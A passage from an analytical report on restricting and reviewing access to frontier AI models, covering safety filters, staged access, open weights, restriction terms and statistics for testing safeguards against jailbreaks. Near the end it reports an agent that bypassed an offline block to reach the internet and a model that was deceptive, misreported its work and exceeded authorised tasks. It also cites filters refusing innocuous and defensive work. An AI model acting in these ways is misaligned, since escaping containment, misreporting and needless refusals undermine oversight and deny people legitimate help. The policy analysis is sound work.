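The evidence that the filters work is fairly good, but most of it comes from Anthropic. The filters stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Outside testers competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they do much damage.

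Shortly before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that no developer it knew of yet had the highly robust safeguards that such a model needed. It called making them both strong and precise "a major challenge". Fable's first filters gave up much of the precision. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Security researchers had similar trouble. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

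The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the design by arguing that the practical alternative to Fable was Opus for everyone. A user whom the filters send back to Opus 5% of the time still gets the better model the rest of the time. This argument is good for a programmer who meets an occasional false alarm but poor for a biologist, who got Opus for nearly everything that mattered to her work.

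Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable has been allowed since September to look for software flaws but not to write *exploits*, programs that use those flaws to attack. The company expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions by the cyber filters. Part of that drop came from permitting a new kind of work, so it doesn't measure how much better the filters had become at telling attackers from defenders. The change helps defenders, who can patch a flaw once they know about it, but an attacker could use Fable to find a flaw and another model to write the exploit.

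People whose work is still blocked can apply for access to Mythos through one of two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The life sciences programme removes only the filters that interfere with biologists' work. This is better than giving every trusted partner the unrestricted model, because a dishonest employee at a drug company would gain no help with hacking.

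The main weakness of this design is that the public product contains the dangerous ability. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that safeguards prevent Fable from providing any unique offensive capability, but anyone who completely defeated the cyber safeguards would in effect have Mythos.

### Astra's cyber functions and Argon's closed launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with different limits for different users. The public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create demonstration exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The model refuses more types of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave full cyber access to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, but declined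 to name the companies.

This is staged access. The next group was to be defenders in Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers announced in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Nobody outside the company could tell from this phrase when the condition had been met.

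OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Defenders were already meeting high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's remedy is to give defenders more permissive tools if they accept stronger verification, limits on scope and closer oversight. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as community banks, local governments and volunteer software maintainers. The subsidy matters because a small water company that passes every check may still be unable to afford the model.

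Google took a simpler first step with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it released the model only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer can impose a closed launch immediately because it doesn't require a filter that can tell attackers from defenders. But it also delays everyone who wants the model for work that raises no safety concerns, such as translation. The delay was short for Argon, which became generally available on 13 October (TecAdmin, 2026). Google then gave cyber defenders a preview of its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks before everyone else.

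For a delay of two weeks, closing the whole launch is probably better than hastily building a filter that annoys users for months. If the danger will last longer, Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs are better, because most customers can use the model while the developer works on the hard part. They also show the developer how often its safeguards fail in real use, which it cannot learn from a model that hardly anyone has.

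### Authorising uses instead of models

Anthropic's biology programme grants permission for a particular kind of work. Konrad and colleagues would take this approach in sensitive fields generally. They argue that a model's ability varies so much between similar tasks that banning it outright forbids uses where it beats the alternatives, while approving it outright permits uses where it is unreliable. For example, a model might be acceptable for drafting letters but not for diagnosing patients unsupervised.

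Their scheme requires each use to have a responsible party, a way to appeal, a defined scope, outputs that someone can check, and monitoring after release. One suggested measurement is the share of logged requests that fall within the declared scope. If a security firm has permission to test its clients' software and 9,400 of its 10,000 requests concern that software, the share is 94%. For a dangerous capability, someone would still have to read the other 600, because one of them could be an attack.

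A general model has too many uses for a regulator to license each one. A coding model may work on a recipe website and a power station's control software on the same day. Most requests for approval would waste everyone's time. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about testing, arguing that the range of uses is too broad for developers to assess every significant risk before release.

A developer can keep the number of licences manageable by requiring them only for the few uses that its evaluation finding concerns and permitting all others. Fable works roughly this way. Its users need no approval to write tax software, but a company that wants the model to write exploits must apply for Mythos. This approach depends on filters that can recognise the restricted uses. Filters can't determine a user's purpose from the request alone, since an attacker and a software maintainer may ask the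 model to find the same flaw in the same words. Verifying who the user is provides some of the missing information.

The reverse arrangement, which allows only listed tasks, is safer when the developer can't reliably recognise dangerous requests or suspects dangers it hasn't tested for. For example, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product can have software checked and patched with Mythos's help but can't use the model for anything else. This restriction sacrifices much of the model's value, so it makes more sense alongside a filtered public model than in place of one.

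### Why open weights change the choice

Nearly every measure in the table of restrictions requires the developer to control access, which it can't do once people have downloaded an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Requiring uses to be authorised would still constrain a hospital that runs its own copy, since a regulator can inspect the hospital, but it wouldn't stop a criminal.

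The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide before release whether to restrict it, and should do so at a lower probability of danger than for a model on its own servers. Suppose that a dangerous model does one unit of harm for each month in use, and that a needless restriction does one unit in total. If the developer would notice the harm and withdraw a hosted model after a month, a wrong release does one unit of harm. The developer should then restrict the model if the probability of danger exceeds 1/2, by the formula for acting on doubt. If attackers could use an open-weight copy for 24 months, a wrong release does 24 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 1/25, or 4%.

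Supporters of open release can reply that this underestimates what people lose. Researchers can study an open-weight model's internal workings, and a clinic can run it without sending patient records to anyone. If these benefits raise the loss from a needless restriction to three units, the threshold becomes 11%. Supporters can also argue that the marginal risk is low if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, but they need evidence that it is equally capable in the field concerned, because two models with similar general scores may differ greatly at finding software flaws.

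A hosted release cannot be fully reversed either. Anthropic filters for distillation partly because someone could copy Fable's abilities into another model and release that model without adequate safeguards. Withdrawing Fable would not remove those abilities from the copy. But distillation takes time and many requests, which gives the developer a chance to detect it.

A developer that wants to publish a model's parameters can begin with a hosted release. All eight November 2026 models in TecAdmin's survey, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, were available only through hosted services. Over several months of hosted use, the developer would learn how often people attempt misuse and what they try to do. The developer would still have to test separately what attackers could achieve by training the model further on their own computers, and leave a margin for better techniques that appear after the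 parameters are public.

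## Setting the length of a restriction and its reviews

The invented company set a 90-day term for its closed launch, but its test results give no reason to choose 90 days over 30 or 300. Evaluations measure what a model can do now, while how long a restriction stays worthwhile depends mostly on outside events, such as what rivals release and how quickly defenders repair their systems. These events are hard to predict, so a developer has to decide in advance when to review the restriction and what happens to it if no review takes place.

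### Four designs

| Design | If nobody acts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Term that lapses | The restriction ends on a fixed date | Nobody has to prove anything to end it; anyone who wants a new restriction needs a new finding |
| Renewable term | The restriction ends on a fixed date | Whoever wants to keep it must show that the danger persists and still warrants this measure |
| Exit condition | The restriction continues | Whoever wants to lift it must show that events have met the condition |
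| Open-ended, with scheduled reviews | The restriction continues | Nobody has a fixed burden, but in practice whoever wants a change must persuade the reviewer |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, which is common. Suppose that on the last day of a restriction there is still a 14% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If restricting a dangerous model prevents 20 times as much harm as a needless restriction causes, restriction is justified above 4.8%, so it should continue. If it prevents only twice as much, the threshold is 33% and the restriction should end. A closed launch, which greatly burdens honest users, is therefore suited to a fixed term that ends unless someone justifies renewing it. A narrow filter can more reasonably stay until its exit condition is met.

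The voluntary government review under Executive Order 14409 lasts up to 30 days and ends whether or not officials have finished testing. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review comes before the release to other trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days.

A restriction can end for reasons other than safety. In its current policy, Anthropic promises that if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will delay its own such model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so the delay could end because a rival had caught up, with the danger unchanged. This is consistent with reasoning about marginal risk, since holding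 back a model achieves less when a rival has an equally dangerous one. However, outsiders would find it hard to check a company's belief about its own lead.

The invented company's provisional limit lasts 45 days while two teams repeat their tests, and ends if both counts are below five on day 45. The rule doesn't cover what happens if the teams haven't finished by then. Readers could conclude either that the limit ends, since the original counts were below five, or that it continues until there are new counts.

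### How older rules handle time

In England, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows a hospital to detain a psychiatric patient for treatment for up to six months, then renew the detention for another six months and after that for a year at a time. Before each renewal, the clinician in charge must examine the patient during the last two months of the current period and report that the legal conditions still hold. Otherwise, the authority to detain ends when the period does. The Mental Health Act 2025 shortens the first period to three months, followed by renewals of three months, six months and then a year at a time. The government is bringing that Act into force in stages, and the older periods apply until this change takes effect.

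The periods get longer because a condition that has lasted a year is likely to last a while longer. A model's parameters are even more stable than such a condition, but its surroundings keep changing. Rivals release new models as quickly in the second year of a restriction as in the first, so there is no good reason to space later reviews further apart.

Rules on driving with epilepsy use time without seizures as evidence that a person can drive safely. In Britain, a person with epilepsy usually has to go twelve months without a seizure before driving a car again. After a single unprovoked seizure, the period can be six months if doctors find no sign of a high risk of another. Lorry and bus drivers with epilepsy need ten years without seizures or epilepsy medication, because a crash in a heavy vehicle can do much more harm. An AI developer could likewise require a longer period without problems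 before lifting a restriction when the possible damage is greater.

When someone is barred from driving after a seizure, a year without another one is informative because they could have had one whether or not they were driving. Time doesn't provide the same evidence about a withheld AI model. Nobody outside the company can misuse the model, so a year without incidents is not evidence of what would happen after release. Time becomes informative only if some people are using the model under observation, which is another reason for staged access.

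In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the manufacturer of a drug with serious risks to run a safety programme, for instance one that allows only certified doctors to prescribe the drug. The restrictions remain in force unless the FDA changes them. By law, the manufacturer must normally assess the programme within 18 months of approval, within three years and in the seventh year, though the FDA can set other dates. These dates suit drugs, because a drug's effects on the body don't change and its rare side effects take years to appear. But if frontier models' abilities double every four months, they will double more than four times in 18 months.

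World trade law has the closest parallel to a restriction based on "cannot rule out". Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, lets a country restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must base the restriction on the relevant information it has, seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time".

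The agreement does not define a reasonable period in days. In 1999 the organisation's Appellate Body considered a Japanese rule that required exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit. It held that the length of a reasonable period depends on the circumstances of each case, including how hard it is to obtain the missing information. Because that information was relatively easy to collect, the Appellate Body found that Japan had not reviewed its rule in time, even though its duty to do so had existed only since 1995.

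A developer that restricts a model provisionally should accept the same duty to investigate. The time limit for AI can also be stricter, since a developer can usually estimate how long its own tests will take.

### What changes while the model stays the same

People get better at using a model as their tools and training methods improve and their budgets grow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that such changes may require new safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same. These changes usually strengthen the case for a restriction. A developer should repeat a small part of its tests every few months, and whenever someone publishes a much better harness or training method.

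Rival models usually weaken the case for a restriction, because it prevents little once attackers can do the same damage with another model. Each release of a strong model without comparable safeguards should therefore prompt a check of the restriction. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that this check has to consider each group of users separately. A restriction might delay a small hospital's security staff longer than a state agency, because the agency may steal the model or buy access through intermediaries and the hospital's staff can't.

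Defenders prepare by finding flaws, writing patches and getting people to install them. Commey models a launch that gives selected defenders early access before the public release. They gain a head start only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. Let $\mu$ be the rate at which defenders deploy, $\lambda$ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and $\tau$ the length of the early-access period. If the two times are independent and each rate is constant, the probability of a head start is

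$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

The table applies this formula to two sets of illustrative rates from the same study.

| Early-access period | Defenders need 5 months on average, attackers 13 | Defenders need 24 months on average, attackers 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 12 months | 70% | 11% |
| No end | 72% | 11% |

When defenders are quick, most of the benefit of a restriction comes early. The first month adds 18 percentage points, and the seventh adds three. When defenders are slow, no period is long enough, and the developer would do better to help them install patches than to extend the restriction.

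A review can improve on any length chosen at the start because the developer knows more by then. If defenders have finished, or attackers have a substitute, another month of exclusive access gains nothing. If neither has happened, the next month under Commey's model again has an 18% chance of producing a head start, as the first did. But when defenders have missed their schedule, the most likely explanation is that they are slower than the developer assumed and the true chance is lower. This favours short renewable terms over a single long term. Commey's rates are not measurements, so a developer would need its own records of how long patches take.

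The three kinds of change need separate review dates. Reviewers might retest the model every three months, check rival models whenever someone releases a strong one, and check on defenders when the main patches should have reached users. A single annual review would probably come too late for all three.

### Three, six or twelve months

A simple calculation shows how quickly a restriction can go out of date. If the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown by a factor of

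$$2^{t/d}.$$

Suppose the best open-weight models trail the frontier by a fixed number of months. Once they catch up with the restricted model, its capabilities are available elsewhere despite the restriction.

| Length of restriction | Growth if the doubling time is 4 months | Growth if it is 7 months | Exclusive months if open models trail by 4 | Exclusive months if they trail by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
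| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 3 | 3 |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 4 | 7 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about four months. On that figure, a six-month restriction protects an exclusive capability for only its first four months. For cyber capabilities, AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey. In AISI's tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. On the newer figures, a six-month restriction on a cyber model might protect an exclusive capability for its full term or for only the first four months.

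The calculation assumes that the lag is the same for the dangerous ability as for general performance. It also measures the lag from the start of the restriction, whereas researchers measure it from the closed model's release. Rivals can train on a released model's answers, so withholding the model may lengthen the lag.

Another assumption, that attackers can use an open-weight model as soon as it appears, may not hold for all of them. The Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after putting a hosted version on sale. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model. A criminal gang could rent that equipment, but a lone novice probably wouldn't.

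The developer can replace the average lag with an estimate for its own case. If the restricted model can complete tasks $r$ times as long as the best open-weight model can, and both kinds of model improve at the same rate, open-weight models will match the restricted model after $d\log_2 r$ months, where $d$ is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of four months, a model that can complete tasks twice as long has a lead of four months, and one that can complete tasks four times as long has a lead of eight. The developer can check the gap halfway through this period and plan a later review if open-weight models have gained less than expected.

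A restriction may still be worth keeping after month four. In Commey's analysis, once a sophisticated attacker has a substitute, the restriction no longer limits that attacker but still deprives defenders of a tool. Keeping it is then justified only if it prevents enough misuse by casual attackers, or enough irreversible harm, to outweigh the loss to defenders. A developer that renews the restriction in month five should therefore give a different reason from the one it gave at the start.

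### The intervals in use

Most current rules set dates for reports on risk. They don't set an end date for restrictions.

The main rule in Europe is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each of their most capable models on the market. They don't have to update the report if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last one, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model they have already assessed.

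| Rule | Interval | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Voluntary government access before release to other trusted partners |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | At least every 6 months, with exemptions | Updated report on the risks of the most capable models |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months | Published report on all public models and some internal ones |
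| Microsoft, 2025 policy | At least every 6 months | First-stage test for signs of frontier ability |
| Naver, 2024 policy | Every 3 months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Evaluation for loss of control |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Summary of risk assessments for internal use |

The European rule fits restricted models badly. A model whose abilities haven't changed is exempt from the six-monthly update, even though rivals and defenders may have changed a great deal. Signatories must still update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined their case for considering the risk acceptable. That covers risks that turn out worse than expected, but there is no similar requirement to update the report when a restriction has become unnecessary.

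The code does contain a useful model for such a rule. It requires each report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. A developer that imposes a restriction could likewise list the conditions under which its reasons for restricting would no longer apply.

Many company policies tie evaluations to events instead of dates. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds provisions on the timing of evaluations in nine of twelve policies. Of the passages it quotes, only those from Microsoft, Naver and an earlier Anthropic policy give a calendar interval. OpenAI evaluates again after significant changes in how it deploys a model, such as letting users train it further. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a new assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new abilities. This requirement ends when the company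 retires the model or deploys a more capable one, but attackers may keep using the older model after that.

Vague wording makes such promises harder to check than a calendar date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the assessors found that loose commitments made it hard to predict companies' decisions or tell whether they had kept their promises.

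Fixed dates can lead to rushed evaluations, as Anthropic found under its first policy, which committed it to evaluating its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and explained that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a fair reason, because a hurried test is likely to understate a model's ability. But if the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests six months apart, compared with 1.7-fold between tests three months apart.

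Combining frequent small tests with occasional full ones avoids most of this conflict. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute and before a model gets new tools or new groups of users. It also includes a full assessment at least every six months, with the same exemptions as the European code. For a restricted model, the lighter test could use ten of the invented company's 40 programs and hold back the other 30 for the full test.

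The rules themselves also need review. *AI Act Documents* recommends updating the safety chapter of the European code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, so that companies know what to expect. That may be reasonable for a legal text, but the length of the tasks frontier models can complete would grow 64-fold in two years at the faster rate. Any numbers in the text that depend on current abilities would need to be revised more often.

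### Events that should bring a review forward

Commey lists four events that should each lead to a review before the next generation of models:

- the release of new foreign open-weight models
- a material fall in the cost of running models
- evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards
- a failure to deploy promised protections

New foreign models are usually a reason to ease the restriction, provided they match the restricted model in the dangerous ability and not just in general scores.

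Falling costs matter because they let attackers buy more attempts. In AISI's cyber ranges, performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing. If the price falls to a tenth, an attacker can buy ten times the computing on the same budget. Prices already vary widely between models. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its ranges would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models. These estimates cover only the model at advertised prices, not the attackers' time or the cost of reaching a real target. A developer should define in advance what counts as a "material" fall in cost, for example a tenfold one.

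Evidence that the restricted model's safeguards have been removed favours a tighter restriction. But if the safeguards were removed from a rival's open-weight model, attackers now have a better substitute, and the restriction may achieve less.

A failure to deploy protections is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer restricted a model's launch for 90 days so that software makers could fix their programs, and by day 60 few of them have. They are still exposed, which is a reason to extend the restriction, but they may not use the extra time. The developer should find out why they are behind before it decides. If small suppliers lack staff, money for patching may help more than another 90 days.

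The European Commission's code may also require a company to update its report after a serious incident or near miss involving its model or a similar one. This trigger is worth copying because it lets a developer learn from a rival's accident before having one itself.

Evidence that a restriction is hurting defenders should also prompt a review before the scheduled date. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Still, this kind of harm usually leaves no trace, so a developer that receives a complaint about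 such refusals should review the filter promptly.

A restriction also needs a fixed review date, because a company will seldom notice any of these events unless someone is watching for them.

### Lapse by neglect and renewal by habit

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Its supporters want officials to use current evidence to justify renewing a restriction. It can fail in two opposite ways.

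A rule with an end date may lapse because nobody renews it in time. In July 2023, the US government's security programme for high-risk chemical plants expired because Congress hadn't passed an extension, not because it had concluded that the chemicals were safe. A restriction on a model could lapse in the same way if its evaluators were busy with the next launch.

Officials may also renew a rule out of habit. After the 1974 Birmingham bombings, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was to last six months. Parliament renewed and re-enacted it in various forms for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law. People who would be blamed if an attack followed the end of a restriction are tempted to renew it.

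A developer may also profit from renewing a restriction. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that charges trusted partners a high price for exclusive access to a model has a financial reason to keep judging it dangerous. Companies that gain from open release have the opposite incentive, because other people bear much of the harm from misuse.

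Which failure is worse depends on how long each would last. Let $C$ be the cost of one needless term of restriction, $B$ the net benefit of one needed term, and $p$ the probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose that the developer would notice a mistaken lapse and correct it within one term, but that a needless restriction would continue for $n$ terms before anyone questioned it. Continuing by default is then the better rule only if

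$$p > \frac{nC}{nC+B}.$$

If $B$ is 20 times $C$, the threshold is 4.8% when $n$ is 1 and 33% when $n$ is 10. So habitual renewal is a good reason to let restrictions on hosted models end by default, even when a single needless term does little harm. The argument fails for an open-weight release or a biological attack, because the developer cannot correct either within a term. In those cases the restriction should continue by default, and someone should have to review it on a fixed date.

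A restriction can also expire into a milder one. For example, a closed launch could be replaced by a filter with identity checks. This limits the damage if nobody reviews the restriction in time, and honest users can still use most of the model's capabilities. Requiring recent evidence for each renewal makes it harder to renew a restriction out of habit. Anthropic already applies a similar rule to its risk reports, which must describe its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication.

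### A term for the invented company

The company could replace its bare "90 days" with this:

> The closed launch begins on 1 April and lasts 90 days. It ends earlier if outside testers try for two weeks to get attack help past the request filter and fail. To renew it, for at most 90 days at a time, the safety committee must publish its reasons by day 90, using test results no more than 30 days old. If the committee misses the deadline, we will release the model to the public with the filter and identity checks. After two renewals, we may keep the launch closed only if both teams repeat the full test and the model reaches the threshold again. The committee will also review the restriction within ten working days if an open-weight model records five successes on our 40 programs, if the computing cost of our test falls by 90%, if someone demonstrates a repeatable way past the filter, or if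 fixes for fewer than half of the flaws we reported have reached users by day 60.

This is a renewable term with an exit condition, and the company must justify each renewal. At $5,000 per program, testing one rival open-weight model on all 40 programs could cost $200,000. To limit the cost, the company might try ten programs first and run the other 30 only if the model succeeds on at least one.

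The fallback is the riskiest part. A missed deadline would do little harm if only 4% of attacks got through, as the earlier comparison of measures assumed. On that assumption, when the model was 90% likely to be dangerous, a filter with identity checks had an expected loss equivalent to 1.16 attacks a year, compared with 1.00 for a closed launch. But a committee that forgets its deadline may also have forgotten to test the filter. The company should therefore schedule the outside test to finish by day 60, leaving a month to repair the filter before the fallback could take effect.

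## Easing, lifting and reimposing a restriction

Before the hypothetical company ends its closed launch, it should establish which of its reasons for the restriction no longer applies. It can end the closed launch if outside testers spend two weeks trying to get past the request filter and fail. The model will still be able to break into the same programs, so the company is relying on new evidence about the filter, and it may have to bring the restriction back if that evidence proves wrong.

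### Four grounds for lifting

| Ground | What has changed | Evidence needed | What would revive the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding was wrong | Only what people know about the model | A specific fault in the original test, and a repeat test at least as thorough | A later success with better tools |
| Safeguards now suffice | The protections around the model | Determined attempts to defeat them in the product that customers will use | A repeatable way past them |
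| Defenders have caught up | The targets | Records that repairs have reached users, and failed attacks on repaired systems | New flaws that the repairs missed |
| Comparable models are freely available | The alternatives open to attackers | The other models' results on the same dangerous tasks, and details of who can use them | Withdrawal of the other models, or signs that they are weaker than they looked |

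A single negative retest is weak evidence that the original finding was wrong. After a positive result on the better of the two invented tests from the comparison with diagnosis, the model had a 29.6% chance of having the dangerous ability. An independent negative result lowers this to 8.6%, which is still above the 4.8% at which restriction became worthwhile. A second negative result would lower it to 2%.

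The developer can do better by finding out what was wrong with the original test. It can then discard the positive result, and one negative result leaves only a 1.2% chance that the model is dangerous. The retest needs tools at least as good as the original's and a budget at least as large, since a dangerous model could pass a weaker test.

Developers can easily overestimate how far defenders have caught up. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla had begun to release fixes, and OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers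 with proposed patches. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), however, the software's owners had already patched everything. Even if they had, attackers could still use a flaw against anyone who hadn't installed the patch. A developer that eases a restriction because defenders have caught up should therefore count installed patches.

It also has to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Two teams can search the same program independently. If they find $a$ and $b$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

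$$\frac{ab}{m}.$$

If one team finds 80 flaws and another finds 60, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 120. Together they have found 100, so about 20 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. A stronger model may find flaws that neither team could have found, so the developer has to make this case again for each new model.

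### Testing safeguards before lifting

When a model with safeguards fails at a dangerous task, the safeguards may have stopped it or it may lack the ability. Testers can find out which by running the same task with the safeguards off and then on. AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and the model broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the model failed 12 times on the same network with its safeguards on, the safeguards would be the likely explanation.

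Twelve failures would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. Let $f$ be the probability that an attempt gets past the safeguards. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good when $n$ is more than about 30.

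| Attempts, with no breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches this allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A single breach in 300 attempts raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Attempts to defeat a safeguard are not independent, so the true bound is weaker than the table suggests. Testers usually try many variations on a few techniques, and if one variation fails, the others are likely to fail too. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If testers make $m$ attempts with each technique, and the results within a technique have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ attempts are worth roughly

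$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose evaluators try each of 15 techniques 20 times, making 300 attempts. If the results for the same technique have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 62 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 4.8%. If every attempt with the same technique gives the same result, they are equivalent to 15, and the bound is about 18%.

Even the adjusted figure assumes that attackers will choose techniques in the same proportions as the testers did, and no calculation from the test data can correct the figure if they don't. Attackers learn from each refusal and repeat whatever works. One person who finds a reliable prompt can use it a thousand times and post it online, after which a breach rate of 0.1% in testing no longer predicts the rate in use. Attackers can also wait for techniques developed after the tests.

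Measuring how much skilled work a breach takes is therefore more informative than counting attempts. Outside testers spent 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the same rule gives an upper bound of about three per 1,000 hours. A hundred attackers working 40 hours each would put in 4,000 hours in a week, so the result doesn't rule out their finding a dozen universal jailbreaks that week. AISI's quicker progress against Fable also suggests that testers differ in skill.

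A full test before lifting a restriction would have these parts:

1. Run the dangerous tasks with safeguards off and on, using the exact version and product that the developer will release.
2. Pay skilled outsiders for successful breaches, and tell them how the filters work, since attackers may find out.
3. Plant mock attacks in ordinary traffic, and record how many the monitoring staff catch and how quickly they stop them.
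4. Run ordinary requests from defenders and researchers, and count false alarms.
5. Repeat the tests for every new version.

The last step can catch protections that have weakened. In early tests, OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, were less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to attempts to bypass their rules, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse before releasing them.

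### Restoring access inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI restored internal access to a long-horizon model, one meant to work for long periods without help, and monitored it. The model had not lost any ability, so the case for easing the restriction rested on safeguards. Monitoring can justify easing a restriction only if staff can stop the model before it does harm.

An incident that September shows how long stopping a model can take. An OpenAI agent in training was supposed to work offline, but it bypassed the block and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A chatbot is a fairly harmless destination, but an agent that had reached a hospital's network could have done a lot of damage in that time.

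OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg (2026) reported that by 17 November OpenAI had resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. Cutting off access addresses the fault directly, so it is a better basis for resuming than a promise to watch more closely. But the agent in September was already meant to be offline, so OpenAI also needs evidence that the new barrier works. It could test the barrier by instructing an agent to try to escape.

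### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

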